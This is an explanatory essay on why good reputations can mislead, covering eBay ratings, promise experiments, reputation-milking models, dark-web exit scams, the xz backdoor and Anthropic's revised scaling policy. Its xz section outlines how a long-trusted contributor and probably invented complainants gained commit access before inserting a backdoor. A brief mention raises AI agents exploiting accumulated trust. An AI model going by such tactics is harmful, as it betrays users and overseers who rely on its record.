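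The modern diamond trade in New York comes closer to the model. In *Opting Out of the Legal System* (1992), the legal scholar Lisa Bernstein described how dealers passed very valuable stones to each other on credit and often sealed a deal with a handshake and a traditional blessing. Members of the Diamond Dealers Club had to bring their disputes to the club's arbitrators. An arbitrator's decision stayed private as long as the loser paid. If he didn't, the club displayed his name in its trading hall and informed diamond exchanges in other countries.

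The privacy rule gives the loser a strong reason to pay, because a dealer who has lost a case can keep his good name by settling promptly. The rule also spares the club's members from having to judge the quarrel, since they only need to know whether a colleague has paid. The institution in the model of the fairs likewise gives everyone a simple fact to act on.

Besides relying on reputation, the club could fine, suspend or expel members, and New York's courts could enforce its arbitration awards. Many dealers also belonged to the same close religious communities, where a disgraced trader could lose more than business. Bernstein's study doesn't separate the effects of these sanctions, but it shows that dealers with access to ordinary courts preferred a system based mainly on their standing in the trade.

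### What a good name is worth on eBay

Online markets allow a cleaner test because the same person can trade under two names. In *The Value of Reputation on eBay*, Resnick, Zeckhauser, Swanson and colleagues (2006) worked with an established seller of vintage postcards. He sold one of each pair of matched lots under his usual identity, which had an excellent record, and the other under a new identity created for the experiment. Earlier studies had compared different sellers, whose photographs, descriptions or service might also have differed. Here the seller was the same and the lots were matched, so the main difference was the record.

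Buyers were willing to pay the established identity 8.1 per cent more. A second experiment compared new identities with one or two negative ratings to new identities with none. To the researchers' surprise, the negative ratings made no difference to what buyers would pay.

An 8 per cent premium can deter a seller from cheating when the gain is modest. In the coffee trade of the earlier examples, it would allow an established roaster to sell a sack for about $27 instead of $25. Suppose a roaster who cheats can start again under a new name and sell as much as before, losing only the extra $2 a month. If his discount factor is d, the premium from next month on is worth 2d/(1 − d), which is $18 when d is 0.9 but only $8 when d is 0.8. Cheating gains him $15, so he would deliver in the first case and cheat in the second. If a new name could earn the same premium within seven months, he would lose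 at most $14 and would gain by cheating however patient he was. The premium also does not deter a seller who is about to leave the market.

The experiment measured how much buyers trusted a good record, but it could not test whether having one made the seller more honest, because the same man supplied the goods under every name and delivered them all. Evidence that sellers respond to their ratings comes from other work, such as the eBay study by Klein and colleagues.

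Ratings are also less useful when almost everyone has a good one. Hu, Rong and Van Kleek (2026) report in *Dissociative Identity* that nearly all Airbnb listings have between 4.5 and 5 stars, and that much of the rise in ratings reflects laxer standards rather than better service.

Lenient ratings can make it hard to tell careful sellers from careless ones. Suppose half the sellers in a market are careful and half are careless, and a buyer wants to be 80 per cent sure that she has found a careful one. Careful sellers get five stars from 98 per cent of their customers. She needs three five-star reviews in a row if customers give careless sellers five stars half the time, but 17 if they do so 90 per cent of the time. This assumes reviews are independent and honest, and fake or reluctant reviews would raise the number further.

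A poor review is more informative than a good one in both markets. When customers are lenient, a careless seller is five times as likely as a careful one to get fewer than five stars. The postcard experiment suggests that buyers may not always use this information, at least when the seller is new and the goods are cheap.

### Promises nobody can check

In all these markets, some people would have kept their promises anyway. A historian reading merchants' letters can't tell an honest agent from one who was afraid of losing business, because both behaved the same way. In a laboratory, researchers can remove the risk of losing business and measure how often people still keep their promises.

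Charness and Dufwenberg (2006), in *Promises and Partnership*, paired strangers anonymously for a single game. The first player could opt out, which gave each player $5. If she stayed in, the second player could take $14 and leave her with nothing, or cooperate and take $10. If he cooperated, a die roll gave her $12 with a probability of 5/6 and nothing otherwise. A first player who received nothing therefore couldn't know whether her partner had cheated her or she had been unlucky with the die.

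Without any communication, 44 per cent of second players cooperated. When they could first send a written message, which often contained a promise, 67 per cent did. That increase made trusting profitable on average for first players. A first player gave up $5 by staying in, and could then expect $10 if her partner cooperated and nothing otherwise. Her expected return was therefore $4.40 without messages and $6.70 with them. The share of first players who stayed in was also higher when they had received a message, at 74 per cent compared with 56 per cent.

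Messages had this effect even though they were unenforceable, the participants would not meet again, and the partner couldn't detect a breach. The researchers attributed the effect to guilt. A promise leads the other person to expect more, and people dislike falling short of what they believe others expect.

Vanberg (2008), in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?*, tested whether people keep promises to avoid the guilt of disappointing others or, more simply, because they want to keep their own word. Pairs of participants exchanged messages before they knew which of them would make the decision. He then gave half of them new partners. The person deciding knew about the switch and could read what someone else had promised the new partner, but the partner didn't know about the switch. Partners therefore had the same expectations with or without a switch. If guilt were the whole explanation,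 people should have kept a stranger's promise as often as their own.

In Vanberg's experiment, people cooperated more often with a partner they had made a promise to than with a new partner who had received a promise from someone else. Vanberg concluded that people prefer to keep their word regardless of what others expect. If the result carries over to business, a customer who relies on an employee's sense of obligation may lose that protection when someone else takes over the job.

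These experiments set only a loose limit on how much reputation can explain. The second player in Charness and Dufwenberg's game gained only $4 by taking the money, and a person who resists $4 might still steal a cargo of pepper. Participants may also bring to the laboratory habits they learned in places where others could find out if they cheated. And a third of the second players took the money even when they could send a message. At that rate, a buyer who risks $25 to gain $7 would lose money on average.

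### Honour that others can detect

The economist Robert Frank argued in *Passions Within Reason* (1988) that a lasting preference for keeping one's word can benefit a person if others can recognise it, even though an honest person passes up profits that a cheat would take. Emotions such as guilt show in a person's face, voice and manner, and are hard to fake. Someone who would feel too guilty to cheat is therefore a more attractive partner and gets offers that a purely calculating person doesn't, including deals in which nobody could ever prove a breach. The honest disposition works as a commitment device only if it is genuine, because a person who adopted honesty as a tactic would abandon it when nobody could see. The signs Frank describes are bodily, so it is unclear whether an AI system could have anything like them.

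The signs don't have to be perfect. Suppose half of all roasters are honourable and always deliver, while the others never do when they can get away with it. The café owner needs about a 78 per cent chance of delivery, so she won't buy from a roaster she knows nothing about. Now suppose that when she meets roasters, 90 per cent of the honourable ones seem honest but only 20 per cent of the others do. The chance that a roaster who seems honest will deliver is 0.45/(0.45 + 0.10), or about 82 per cent, so she buys from him. If dishonourable roasters learn to seem honest 30 per cent of the time, the chance falls to 75 per cent and she no longer buys.

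The example also suggests why honest people and impostors might coexist. When nearly everyone is honest, people have little reason to examine each other closely, and impostors do well. As impostors multiply, closer scrutiny becomes worth the trouble, which favours honest people again. Frank expected a mixed population for this reason. In Krellner and Han's simulations, fakers similarly spread once most people had become trusting.

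Frank's honest person is useful to others because she doesn't recalculate whenever a temptation arises. In *Uncalculating Cooperation Is Used to Signal Trustworthiness*, Jordan, Hoffman, Nowak and Rand (2016) tested whether people try to show that they are like this. Participants decided whether to help someone at a cost to themselves. In one experiment, they could look up the exact cost before deciding or agree to help without looking. In another, the researchers measured how long participants spent considering the cost. An observer then decided how much money to entrust to each participant. Some observers could see how the participant had reached the decision, while others saw only the decision.

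More people helped without checking or deliberating when observers could see how they had decided. Observers trusted these people more than those who helped after weighing the cost, and they did return more of the money entrusted to them. Helping without weighing the cost was therefore evidence of a person's character, even though people did it more when it could earn them trust.

The result makes it harder to separate promise-keeping due to honour from promise-keeping due to reputation. A person may sincerely refuse to weigh what she would lose by keeping her word, and still have acquired that habit because it made others trust her. In Frank's theory, honour has a similar origin. On this view, some of the honesty people show when nobody is watching is an indirect product of reputation.

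On this evidence, reputation alone does less to enforce agreements than the simple theory would suggest. Many people keep small promises without it, and in the trades where it restrained larger temptations, courts, arbitrators or a close community also helped. The evidence for reputation is strongest where people outside a dispute changed whom they dealt with, as Yahya's debtors did. Even there, they acted on an accusation that a merchant had also brought to court, and Yahya looked to a judge to end the boycott.

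## Why can a good record mislead months later?

A roaster who has delivered every sack for two years has an excellent record, but a café owner may still be wrong to pay him in advance next month. He may be about to close. She may be trusting him with far more money than before. He may have changed, or sold the business. Or his new promise may be larger and take longer to keep than any he has kept so far. In some of these cases he was an opportunist all along, and in others he was honest when he earned his record, so no single precaution covers them.

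### The end comes into view

The roaster can still earn 10 a month by delivering or 25 once by cheating. With a monthly discount factor of 0.9 and no planned end to the business, delivering every month is worth 100 to him. If he plans to close after n months, counting this one, it is worth only 100(1 − 0.9ⁿ).

| Months left | Value of honest trade to the end |
|---|---|
| 12 | 71.8 |
| 6 | 46.9 |
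| 3 | 27.1 |
| 2 | 19.0 |
| 1 | 10.0 |

With three months left, he earns more by delivering until the end than by cheating right away, but with two left, honest trade is worth 19, so he earns more by cheating.

If cafés don't know his plans, he can gain even more by waiting. With two months left, he can deliver now and keep the money next month, which is worth 10 + 0.9 × 25, or 32.5. An opportunist who hides his retirement therefore delivers every month except the last, and his record is best just before he cheats.

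If cafés know the date, they can reason backward from the last deal and so have reason to withdraw earlier. Suspecting that the end is near can be reason enough. A café owner who needs a 78 per cent chance of delivery should stop paying once she thinks there is more than a 22 per cent chance that this is his last month.

A false rumour can even come true. Suppose a rumour leads the roaster to expect a 45 per cent chance each month that his customers will leave. His discount factor falls from 0.9 to about 0.5, which lowers the value of honest trade to about 20. He now has reason to cheat, although he never meant to close.

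### More trust than the future is worth

Milking a reputation means earning trust through good conduct and then breaking it for profit. This is possible because people hand over more to those they trust. Suppose a café owner gives the roaster $150 to buy her a used grinder at an auction. He hasn't changed since he was delivering $25 sacks, and his coffee trade is still worth $100 to him, but he would now gain by keeping the $150 and losing the trade.

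Growth in ordinary trade does no harm by itself. If she ordered six sacks a month on the usual terms, she would also pay $150 in advance, but his future trade would be worth $600. The danger arises when the money in his hands grows faster than the profit he can expect from staying honest. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) describes this tension with AI agents in mind. In its model, a better reputation attracts more business, which raises both the value of the reputation and the gain from a breach.

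An opportunist also has to decide when to take the money. Suppose he holds $150 of other people's money this month and expects to hold $180 next month. If he waits, he earns $10 now and can take the $180 later, which is worth 10 + 0.9 × 180, or $172. That is more than the $150 he could take now, so he behaves. If he expects the amount to stay at $150, waiting is worth only $145, and he takes the money now. People who keep raising the amount they entrust to him may therefore be unknowingly giving him a reason to behave, and a clean record from that period is weak evidence of what he will do once the amount levels off.

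Milking can also be gradual. Mailath and Samuelson (2013), in *Reputations in Repeated Games*, describe a model by Jehiel and Samuelson in which customers judge a firm by how many times it has behaved well and badly, and ignore the order. If customers initially distrust a patient firm, it builds up a good record and then behaves well just often enough to keep them buying. The longer its good record, the more times in a row it can cheat before they stop. If cafés buy as long as the roaster has delivered at least 25 of every 32 sacks (about 78 per cent), then after delivering 100 sacks without fail, he can take the money for the next 28 and deliver none of them before his average falls to that limit.

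### A different person behind the record

A roaster who was honest when he earned his record may since have run into debt, come to care less about his customers, or handed the business to a son. Suppose 3 per cent of trustworthy roasters change in this way each month, and none change back. After a year without fresh evidence, 0.97¹², or about 69 per cent, are still trustworthy. If those who have changed never deliver, a café owner who was once certain of her roaster should stop paying in advance after nine months without news, when the chance that he is still trustworthy falls below 78 per cent.

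She usually has fresh evidence, since she sees whether each sack arrives. How much she can learn from it depends on how a roaster behaves after he has changed. The table assumes that she was certain of him a year ago and that he has delivered every month since.

| How often a changed roaster still delivers | Chance that he is still trustworthy |
|---|---|
| Never | 97% |
| Half the time | 94% |
| Nine times in ten | 80% |
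| Always | 69% |

If a changed roaster always delivers ordinary sacks, she learns no more from a year of deliveries than from a year of silence. In every row, her next sack has at least about a 97 per cent chance of arriving. The rows differ in how far she can rely on him for something that only a trustworthy roaster would do.

### Promises that come due late

Suppose half of all roasters would keep any promise, while the other half would break one to gain more than $100. All of them deliver $25 sacks. After two years of deliveries, the chance that a particular roaster would keep any promise is still one half, because both kinds of roaster keep promises this small.

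He now asks the café owner to lend him $200 for a new roasting machine and promises to repay it in a year. She has seen him keep his word 24 times out of 24. But the loan is worth more to him than his future trade, and he has a year to change. If trustworthy roasters change at 3 per cent a month, a roaster who is trustworthy now has a 0.69 chance of staying so for the year. The chance that he is trustworthy now is 0.5, so the chance that he will still be the kind who repays is 0.5 × 0.69, or about 35 per cent.

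His perfect record is accurate, and it would be a good guide to how he would handle another small order. It covers only small, quick favours, which people of very different character have reason to do. She would learn more from a single occasion when he could have kept $200 and didn't, but few people see such an occasion before they need to know whether to trust someone.

### Why reputations fade even when nobody changes

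In the cases so far, a good record misled people because something changed or because the record never covered the promise that mattered. Economists have also shown that a reputation can fade even when the party stays the same and expects to keep dealing with others indefinitely.

Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2004), in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, consider a firm that is permanently either committed to one way of acting or ordinary. Customers see only a noisy signal of what it does. If the committed conduct goes against the firm's immediate interest, an ordinary firm cannot keep up a reputation for it forever, and customers almost certainly discover eventually that the firm is ordinary.

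If customers expected an ordinary firm to provide high quality every time, they would learn nothing from reviews. A bad review would not hurt the firm, so it would have no reason to make the effort. An ordinary firm must therefore cut corners at least occasionally, and this gradually shows in its reviews.

In the earlier example, high quality earns a firm a good review 90 per cent of the time and low quality 50 per cent. Suppose customers are 99 per cent sure that the firm is committed, and believe that an ordinary firm would cut corners one time in five. A bad review lowers their confidence only to about 98 per cent, so the firm risks little each time it cuts corners. But if it does so one time in five, only 82 per cent of its reviews will be good, and after about 310 reviews, on average, customers will be 99 per cent sure that it is ordinary. If an ordinary firm cuts corners only one time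 in twenty, this takes about 4,400 reviews.

A patient firm can still gain almost as much from its reputation as Levine and Fudenberg's theorem predicts, because the theorem concerns what the firm can expect at the outset, and most of the gain may come before the reputation fades. Customers who arrive late do worse, and Cripps and colleagues note that customers may therefore care about how early they arrive. The reputation's fading depends on noise in what customers observe. If everyone saw every act without error, a single breach would expose the firm, and fear of exposure could keep it honest indefinitely.

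Holmstrom (1999), in *Managerial Incentive Problems*, finds a similar decline over a manager's career. A manager's output depends on ability, effort and luck, and at first nobody, including the manager, knows how able the manager is. Employers pay each period's wage in advance, based on the output they expect. The manager therefore works hard to look able, although employers allow for this when they judge ability. As results accumulate, each new one changes employers' beliefs less, so effort falls towards zero.

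The decline can be large. Suppose employers learn as much about a manager from a single result as they knew at the start, and the discount factor is 0.9. An extra dollar of output in the first period then adds $1.56 to the present value of the manager's future wages. In the thirteenth period it adds 44 cents, and in the sixty-first about 13 cents. Efficient effort would require a gain of exactly one dollar, so new managers work too hard and established ones too little. As support, Holmstrom cites a 1981 study by Medoff and Abraham that found younger people more productive than older ones in the same job categories, though he calls its evidence "not overwhelmingly strong".

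Competition may slow the decline. In Hörner's *Reputation and Competition*, the threat of losing disappointed customers to another firm keeps good firms working hard. But customers have to carry out the threat even when a good firm was unlucky, which forces good firms out of the market. If honest effort succeeds 90 per cent of the time and a customer leaves after one failure, a good firm has a 28 per cent chance of keeping that customer through twelve purchases.

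### Something left to prove

Cripps and colleagues suggest that a reputation lasts only if something keeps renewing doubt about a party's type. The possibility that the type has changed renews this doubt, which makes an old record less informative but also gives the party a reason to keep proving itself.

In Holmstrom's model, workers keep making an effort throughout their careers if their ability fluctuates. Suppose the variance of the random change in ability each period is a tenth of the variance in output due to luck, and the discount factor is 0.9. An extra dollar of output then raises the present value of future wages by about 71 cents, however long the career has lasted.

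Mailath and Samuelson reached a similar result for firms in 2001, and their survey restates it. A competent firm can choose to make an effort, an inept one can't, and customers pay what they expect the product to be worth. Suppose a working product is worth $1 to a customer, and the product works 90 per cent of the time with effort and 50 per cent without. If customers are 99.99 per cent sure that the firm is competent, the next price is less than 0.02 cents lower after a failure than after a success, so the firm gains little from making an effort.

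Now suppose that each period there is a 3 per cent chance that a new owner replaces the old one without customers noticing, and that half of new owners are inept. Customers can then never be more than 98.5 per cent sure that the firm is competent. At that level, a failure instead of a success costs the firm about 2.4 cents, more than a hundred times as much as before. If effort costs little enough, a competent firm makes it every time, so the firm can benefit from its customers' constant fear that it has become inept.

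This result depends on Mailath and Samuelson's assumption that customers act only on their current belief about the firm. If customers could agree to boycott the firm for a while after every failure, they could keep it working hard even if its owner never changed.

Changes of type can also produce repeated betrayal. In *Public Trust and Government Betrayal*, Phelan (2001) tries to explain why some governments keep taxes or currencies stable for long periods and then suddenly default or freeze bank accounts. In his model, households decide each year whether to produce. A good government always taxes output at a fixed rate, while a bad one can confiscate everything. Governments occasionally change from good to bad or back, and households see only what a government does.

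Bad governments have to be unpredictable about whether they confiscate. If they always confiscated, a single year of restraint would convince households that a government was good, so a bad one would gain by restraining itself. If they never confiscated, households would trust every government, and a bad one could confiscate without losing their trust.

The table applies Phelan's equations to a country with a tax rate of 20 per cent and a discount factor of 0.9. Producing costs a household half of what it would keep after tax, and each government has a 1 per cent chance per year of changing type.

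| Quiet years since the last confiscation | Belief that the government is good | Households that produce | Chance of confiscation this year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 21% | 50% |
| 1 | 3% | 41% | 50% |
| 2 | 7% | 58% | 50% |
| 3 | 14% | 74% | 50% |
| 4 | 29% | 87% | 50% |
| 5 | 58% | 100% | 42% |
| 6 or more | 99% | 100% | 1% |

Households return to production gradually, and a bad government confiscates with certainty once all of them are producing, so after six quiet years trust is nearly always justified. But in any year a good government may turn bad without households noticing. It then confiscates at once, so the rare betrayal comes without warning. The published version, Phelan (2006), adds that governments that have recently betrayed trust are more likely than others to do so again, and the table fits this pattern too.

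If types were permanent, even a bad government in this country would never confiscate, as long as households initially had some small hope that it was good. If there is even a tiny chance that its type will change, this no longer holds, however patient the government is. Mailath and Samuelson's model differs because its competent firm is trying to avoid being mistaken for an inept one, which it can do only by continuing to make a small effort. Phelan's bad government is trying to pass for a good one, and it can take the most when households trust it completely.

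### Testing the usual remedies

An obvious response to change is to give recent conduct more weight. Suppose accidents destroy 5 per cent of an honest roaster's sacks, and a roaster delivers 24 sacks before one fails to arrive. The roaster's average delivery rate is still 96 per cent. But if 3 per cent of honest roasters change each month and then send nothing, the chance that this roaster has changed rises from 3 to 38 per cent after the missing sack.

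Recent conduct deserves more weight the faster people change. In Holmstrom's model, all past results deserve equal weight if ability never changes. If ability fluctuates as in the example above, the latest result deserves 27 per cent of the total weight, and each earlier result deserves about 73 per cent as much as the one after it. If the variance of the fluctuations is a tenth as large, the latest result deserves less than 10 per cent.

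Recency weighting also limits gradual milking of a good reputation. If cafés count only the last ten deliveries, three failures bring the roaster below 78 per cent, whatever he did before.

But a short memory weakens deterrence, because the punishment ends when buyers forget. Suppose cafés avoid a roaster for a set number of months after a failure and then trust him again. At a discount factor of 0.9, losing two months of trade is enough to deter him from stealing $25. Deterring a $50 theft takes six months, and no length of memory would deter him from stealing more than $100.

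If only recent actions are visible, some parties would repeatedly build a reputation and then exploit it. Mailath and Samuelson describe a model by Liu and Skrzypacz in which customers see only a firm's last few actions. As soon as all of those are good, an ordinary firm cheats, then slowly restores its record until it can cheat again. Customers understand this and buy anyway, because the firm may be one that never cheats.

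A better design may be to have a third party keep the record for customers. In a model by Ekmekci, also from the survey, a ratings agency sees the firm's full history of noisy results but shows customers only its current rating. Customers can't work out the firm's type from that rating, so its reputation lasts indefinitely. The agency occasionally punishes the firm with a low rating, and this threat keeps the firm working hard. The arrangement works only if customers trust the agency and it doesn't sell good ratings.

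The café owner can protect herself against milking by limiting how much she entrusts to the roaster. If his discount factor is 0.9, his future trade is worth $100 to him, so she can safely entrust him with up to that amount. She has to lower the limit if he may be about to close, to about $47 if he has six months left and $27 if he has three. She also has to guess how patient he is, since the limit is only $50 if his discount factor is 0.8. If he has changed and no longer cares about the future, a limit won't stop him from cheating, but it caps her loss. The drawback is that she never makes the $200 loan, however honest he is, and never finds out whether he would have repaid it.

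A final payment, such as a pension or the return of a bond, gives people a reason to behave at the end. In his last month the roaster gains $15 more by cheating than by delivering. To offset that gain, a payment made a month later on condition that he delivers has to be at least $15/0.9, or about $17. To make him return $150, the payment would have to be about $156. Whoever owes the payment then has a reason to find fault with the last sack, so someone both sides trust has to hold the money.

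Honest people also pay for this protection. If the roaster saves up the 17 in equal parts over his final year, and his discount factor reflects only impatience, the delay costs him about 7 per cent of the value of that year's profits. Gatta and colleagues find the same trade-off with stakes, deposits that a party forfeits for misconduct. A larger stake makes a breach less tempting but honest business more expensive, which can affect the party's effort.

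The chance to sell a good name can give its owner a reason to protect it until the end. Career incentives normally disappear as people approach retirement, but Tadelis (2001), in *The Market for Reputations as an Incentive Mechanism*, finds that a market for firms' reputations gives young and old owners equally strong incentives. The retiring roaster would deliver his last sacks if a clean record raised the price of his business enough.

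The sale also puts a different person behind the record. According to *Who Wants a Good Reputation?* (Mailath and Samuelson, 2000), competent firms tend to buy average reputations and improve them, while inept firms gain more by buying low reputations, or high ones that they then deplete. A bad buyer could outbid a good one. For example, an honest newcomer who could win the cafés' trust within two months would pay at most 19 (10 + 9) to skip the wait. A cheat whom nobody would trust under his own name would pay up to 25, which he could recover from the first order.

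## What happened when trusted people and organisations changed course?

A roaster with years of good deliveries may break a promise to a café for different reasons. He may have planned from the start to win its trust and vanish with a large payment. His incentives may have changed because he fell into debt and now needs cash more than future orders. Or he may have sincerely changed his mind, for example after learning that the farm he promised to buy from mistreats its workers.

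The threat of a bad reputation works differently in each case. Someone who plans a deception has already decided to sacrifice their reputation. A roaster in debt might still deliver if his reputation were worth more to him than the money. A roaster who now thinks the promise was wrong may accept losing customers, and a heavy penalty could push him into keeping a promise he ought to drop. Outsiders often can't tell which of these happened, even afterwards.

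### eBay sellers on their way out

Cabral and Hortacsu (2010), in *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation*, studied the histories of a panel of eBay sellers. Sales grew by 5 per cent a week before a seller's first negative rating and shrank by 8 per cent a week after it. A seller starting with 100 sales a week would have 163 after ten weeks at the first rate, or 43 after ten weeks at the second.

In the postcard experiment, by contrast, one or two negative ratings made no difference to what buyers would pay a new seller. Both results can be right, since Cabral and Hortacsu measured the number of sales, not the price, and a seller whose business is growing has more to lose than a newcomer. But their study was observational, so some of the fall may have another cause. For example, a seller who becomes ill may get negative ratings for posting parcels late and also sell less because they list fewer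 goods.

Later negative ratings arrived 25 per cent faster than a seller's first and did much less damage. A seller who has lost a spotless record has less to protect, so he may take less care. Buyers may also be quicker to complain about a seller whom others have already criticised.

Sellers with poor reputations were more likely to leave eBay, and just before leaving they received more negative feedback than their lifetime average. They may have stopped delivering because they had no future sales to lose, like the retiring roaster. They could also have done badly without ever meaning to cheat, and given up because of their ratings.

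In either case, the warning comes late. Suppose a seller gets 100 orders a week, worth $20 each, and stops shipping them. If buyers wait two weeks before they complain, he collects $4,000 before the first bad rating appears, and everyone who paid him in those two weeks saw a good record.

### Markets that kept their customers' money

Dark web markets are websites where anonymous people trade illegal goods, mostly drugs, for Bitcoin and other digital currencies. No court will enforce their bargains, so they have to rely on reputation more than eBay users do. Reputation seems to work fairly well for keeping sellers in line. *The economic functioning of online drugs markets* reports on more than 1.5 million sales, and only a small proportion got bad ratings. Sellers who got bad ratings lost sales and tended to leave.

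The markets add a safeguard called escrow. A buyer pays into an account that the market controls, and the market releases the money once the goods arrive. This protects the buyer from the seller, but it also gives the market's administrators control of all the money in escrow. In an exit scam, they close the site and keep that money.

In *Collective Dynamics of Dark Web Marketplaces*, ElBahrawy, Alessandretti and colleagues (2019) traced payments at 31 dark web markets from 2011 to 2019. Twelve ended in exit scams, in which administrators closed the market and took users' money. Police raided nine, administrators closed three without taking the money, and seven were still open. Administrators therefore took the money in 12 of the 15 markets they chose to close.

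The best-documented case is Evolution. *Dealing with Uncertainty* (Eschenbaum and Liebert, 2021) describes it as the largest market of its time, with a reputation for stability and professionalism. In mid-March 2015, its administrators blocked withdrawals and blamed technical difficulties. Forum discussions suggest that traders began to realise what was happening after two or three days. Within a week, the site and about $34 million had disappeared.

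Suppose the administrators of such a market earn $1 million a month in commission and hold $34 million of other people's money, which they could steal. That is 34 months' income, whereas the roaster was tempted by two and a half months' profit. If d is their monthly discount factor, honest business is worth 1/(1 − d) million dollars to them, which is more than they could steal only if d is above about 0.97. If they see more than a 3 per cent chance each month that the police will end the business, they gain more by taking the money.

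Nobody outside knows whether Evolution's administrators planned the theft from the beginning or decided on it as the deposits grew, and their record would have looked the same either way. Agora, the main rival, took over much of Evolution's trade, and its administrators could presumably have stolen deposits too. In August 2015 they announced that they were taking the site offline because of security concerns, and returned the funds to buyers and sellers, according to *Reputation Dynamics in a Market for Illicit Drugs* (2017). They may simply have been honest, but they described the closure as temporary, so they may also have wanted to protect their reputation in case they reopened.

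Evolution's closure also hurt sellers who had broken no promise. Those who moved to Agora had to open new accounts with no ratings. Eschenbaum and Liebert tracked them through their public encryption keys, which they used on both sites. The sellers' prices fell by up to 9 per cent on average, with the largest fall after seven to nine weeks, and recovered after about three months, which is also how long a new seller takes to earn a high rating. The average seller lost about $4,800 in revenue.

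Traders kept using such markets after closures. ElBahrawy and colleagues found that total trade recovered within nine days, on average. Five days after a market closed, 85 per cent of the users who would normally have returned to it were trading on another. Two thirds of those who moved went to the same market, usually the one with the most trade. Administrators who ran off therefore lost the reputation attached to one name, but the anonymity that protected them would also let them open another site. Customers were still willing to trust strangers with deposits.

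A similar sequence seems to have happened ten years later. *Abacus Market Conducts Likely Exit Scam*, by TRM Labs, a firm that traces digital currencies, estimates that Abacus Market's share of trade on Western markets that accept Bitcoin rose from 10 per cent in 2022 to over 70 per cent in 2024. In late June 2025 users began to report trouble withdrawing money. The administrator blamed a cyberattack and an influx of customers from another market, and in July the site disappeared. Infosecurity Magazine's *Abacus Market Shutters After Exit Scam, Say Experts* cautions that the police may have closed it. Blocked withdrawals often precede an exit scam, but recognising this sign does little to help customers, because by then they can't get their money out.

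### Two years of useful work on xz

The people behind the xz attack appear to have planned it long in advance. xz Utils is free file-compression software included in many versions of the Linux operating system. Lasse Collin maintained it as an unpaid hobby. In October 2021, someone calling himself Jia Tan sent in a small, harmless improvement. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) reconstructs what followed from public emails and software records.

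More contributions followed, and they look sound in hindsight. From April 2022, people using other names began to complain that the project was moving too slowly, and one urged Collin to hand it over. Collin replied that his capacity was limited, and in late June he wrote that Tan was "practically a co-maintainer already". By the end of 2022 Tan could add code directly, and in March 2023 he published his first release.

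Most of the complainants were probably invented, since their email addresses have turned up nowhere else. If so, this was a small Sybil attack, in which someone creates false identities to manipulate a system. The complainants could help Tan without praising him, by making a tired volunteer feel that he had to accept help when Tan was the only helper available.

On 23 February 2024, about 28 months after the first contribution, Tan added a backdoor to the software. It would have let its makers run commands on affected computers without logging in. New versions went out over the next two weeks, and in March messages from more unfamiliar names urged Linux distributors to adopt the latest one.

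It took 34 days to discover the backdoor, and Tan's reputation played no part in the discovery. Andres Freund, a software developer, found it after noticing that remote logins on his test systems were using too much processing power and that a diagnostic tool was reporting errors. Freund (2024) wrote in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* that he first suspected the version packaged by Debian, a Linux distributor. The fault was actually in the original software. He warned distributors privately on 28 March and the public the next day.

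By then the backdoor had reached development and test versions of Debian and Fedora. Debian went back to an older version of xz and stopped its build machines to reinstall them. The direct damage was therefore modest compared with what an attacker could have done if the backdoored version had spread to ordinary servers.

Collin read the record correctly, but two years of useful code, like the roaster's small deliveries, were consistent with either honesty or patient deceit. That work earned Tan the role of co-maintainer, who could add code without anyone else's approval (The Intercept, 2024). Each good contribution also made the next one less likely to be examined closely, and the attacker needed only one harmful change to go unexamined.

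The prospect of disgrace could hardly deter someone who had apparently invented the name for the deception. He stood to lose the labour he had put into it. If that labour was worth $5,000 a month, 28 months of it was worth $140,000. Anyone who valued secret access to many servers at more than that would still go ahead. Doubling the trial period would raise the figure to $280,000, but honest volunteers would have to serve the longer trial too, and many might not bother.

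### A public pledge rewritten

The AI company Anthropic also announced a change of course. In September 2023 it had published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for limiting catastrophic risks from its AI models. The policy set out capability levels and the safeguards each would require. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. PC Gamer quotes the original wording, under which the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if progress outstrips the company's ability to follow its safety procedures.

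Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, dropped that requirement. Semafor describes the old rule as a binary trigger that would stop training at a certain threshold unless the company could be certain of safety, and the new approach as more flexible. The new version is built around recommendations for the whole industry, a roadmap of safety work, and risk reports with provisions for outside review. An appendix contains commitments related to competitors.

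Both texts leave much to the company's judgement, since even under the old rule someone had to decide which safeguards were adequate. But outsiders could ask a fairly simple question under the old rule, which was whether Anthropic had stopped when its safeguards were not ready. To hold the company to the new policy, they have to judge whether its reports and plans are good enough.

Anthropic said it changed course partly because the industry had not reached the consensus on risks that the company had hoped for, according to *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026). It also argued that if one developer paused while others went on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. Firstpost reports that the company cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. One executive told *TIME*, as quoted by Semafor, that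 unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

These reasons combine changed incentives with a change of mind. Stronger competition made a pause more expensive for Anthropic. The company also claims that a pause would do less good than it once thought, which would be a reason to drop the pledge even without any profit from doing so. An outsider can't tell how much each reason mattered, because a company that cared only about sales could publish the same explanation.

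Critics doubt that the change was as innocent as the company suggests. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it has broken its commitments. One argument for their view is that strong competition tempts a company to train a model before its safeguards are ready, so a promise to pause that lapses under competition lapses when people most need it.

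Anthropic's defenders can argue that the promise was meant to protect the public, and that keeping it helps nobody if doing so makes the public less safe. They can add that Anthropic also promised regular updates in the first version, so readers were warned that the text might change. Whether people think Anthropic betrayed anyone will therefore depend largely on whether they think a lone pause would reduce the danger or just give less careful rivals the lead.

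The pledge lasted 29 months. Outsiders learned of the change immediately because Anthropic (2026) published the new version with an explanation. In the Evolution and xz cases, by contrast, the people responsible hid what they were doing for as long as they could. Anthropic's openness also let critics object, though only after the company had decided.

The clearest penalty was a loss of credibility, for Anthropic and for other AI companies. Mowshowitz writes that some observers now give no weight to safety commitments from any AI company, and he asks why others should make a commitment that Anthropic could not. People may therefore be less likely to believe any company that makes a similar pledge.

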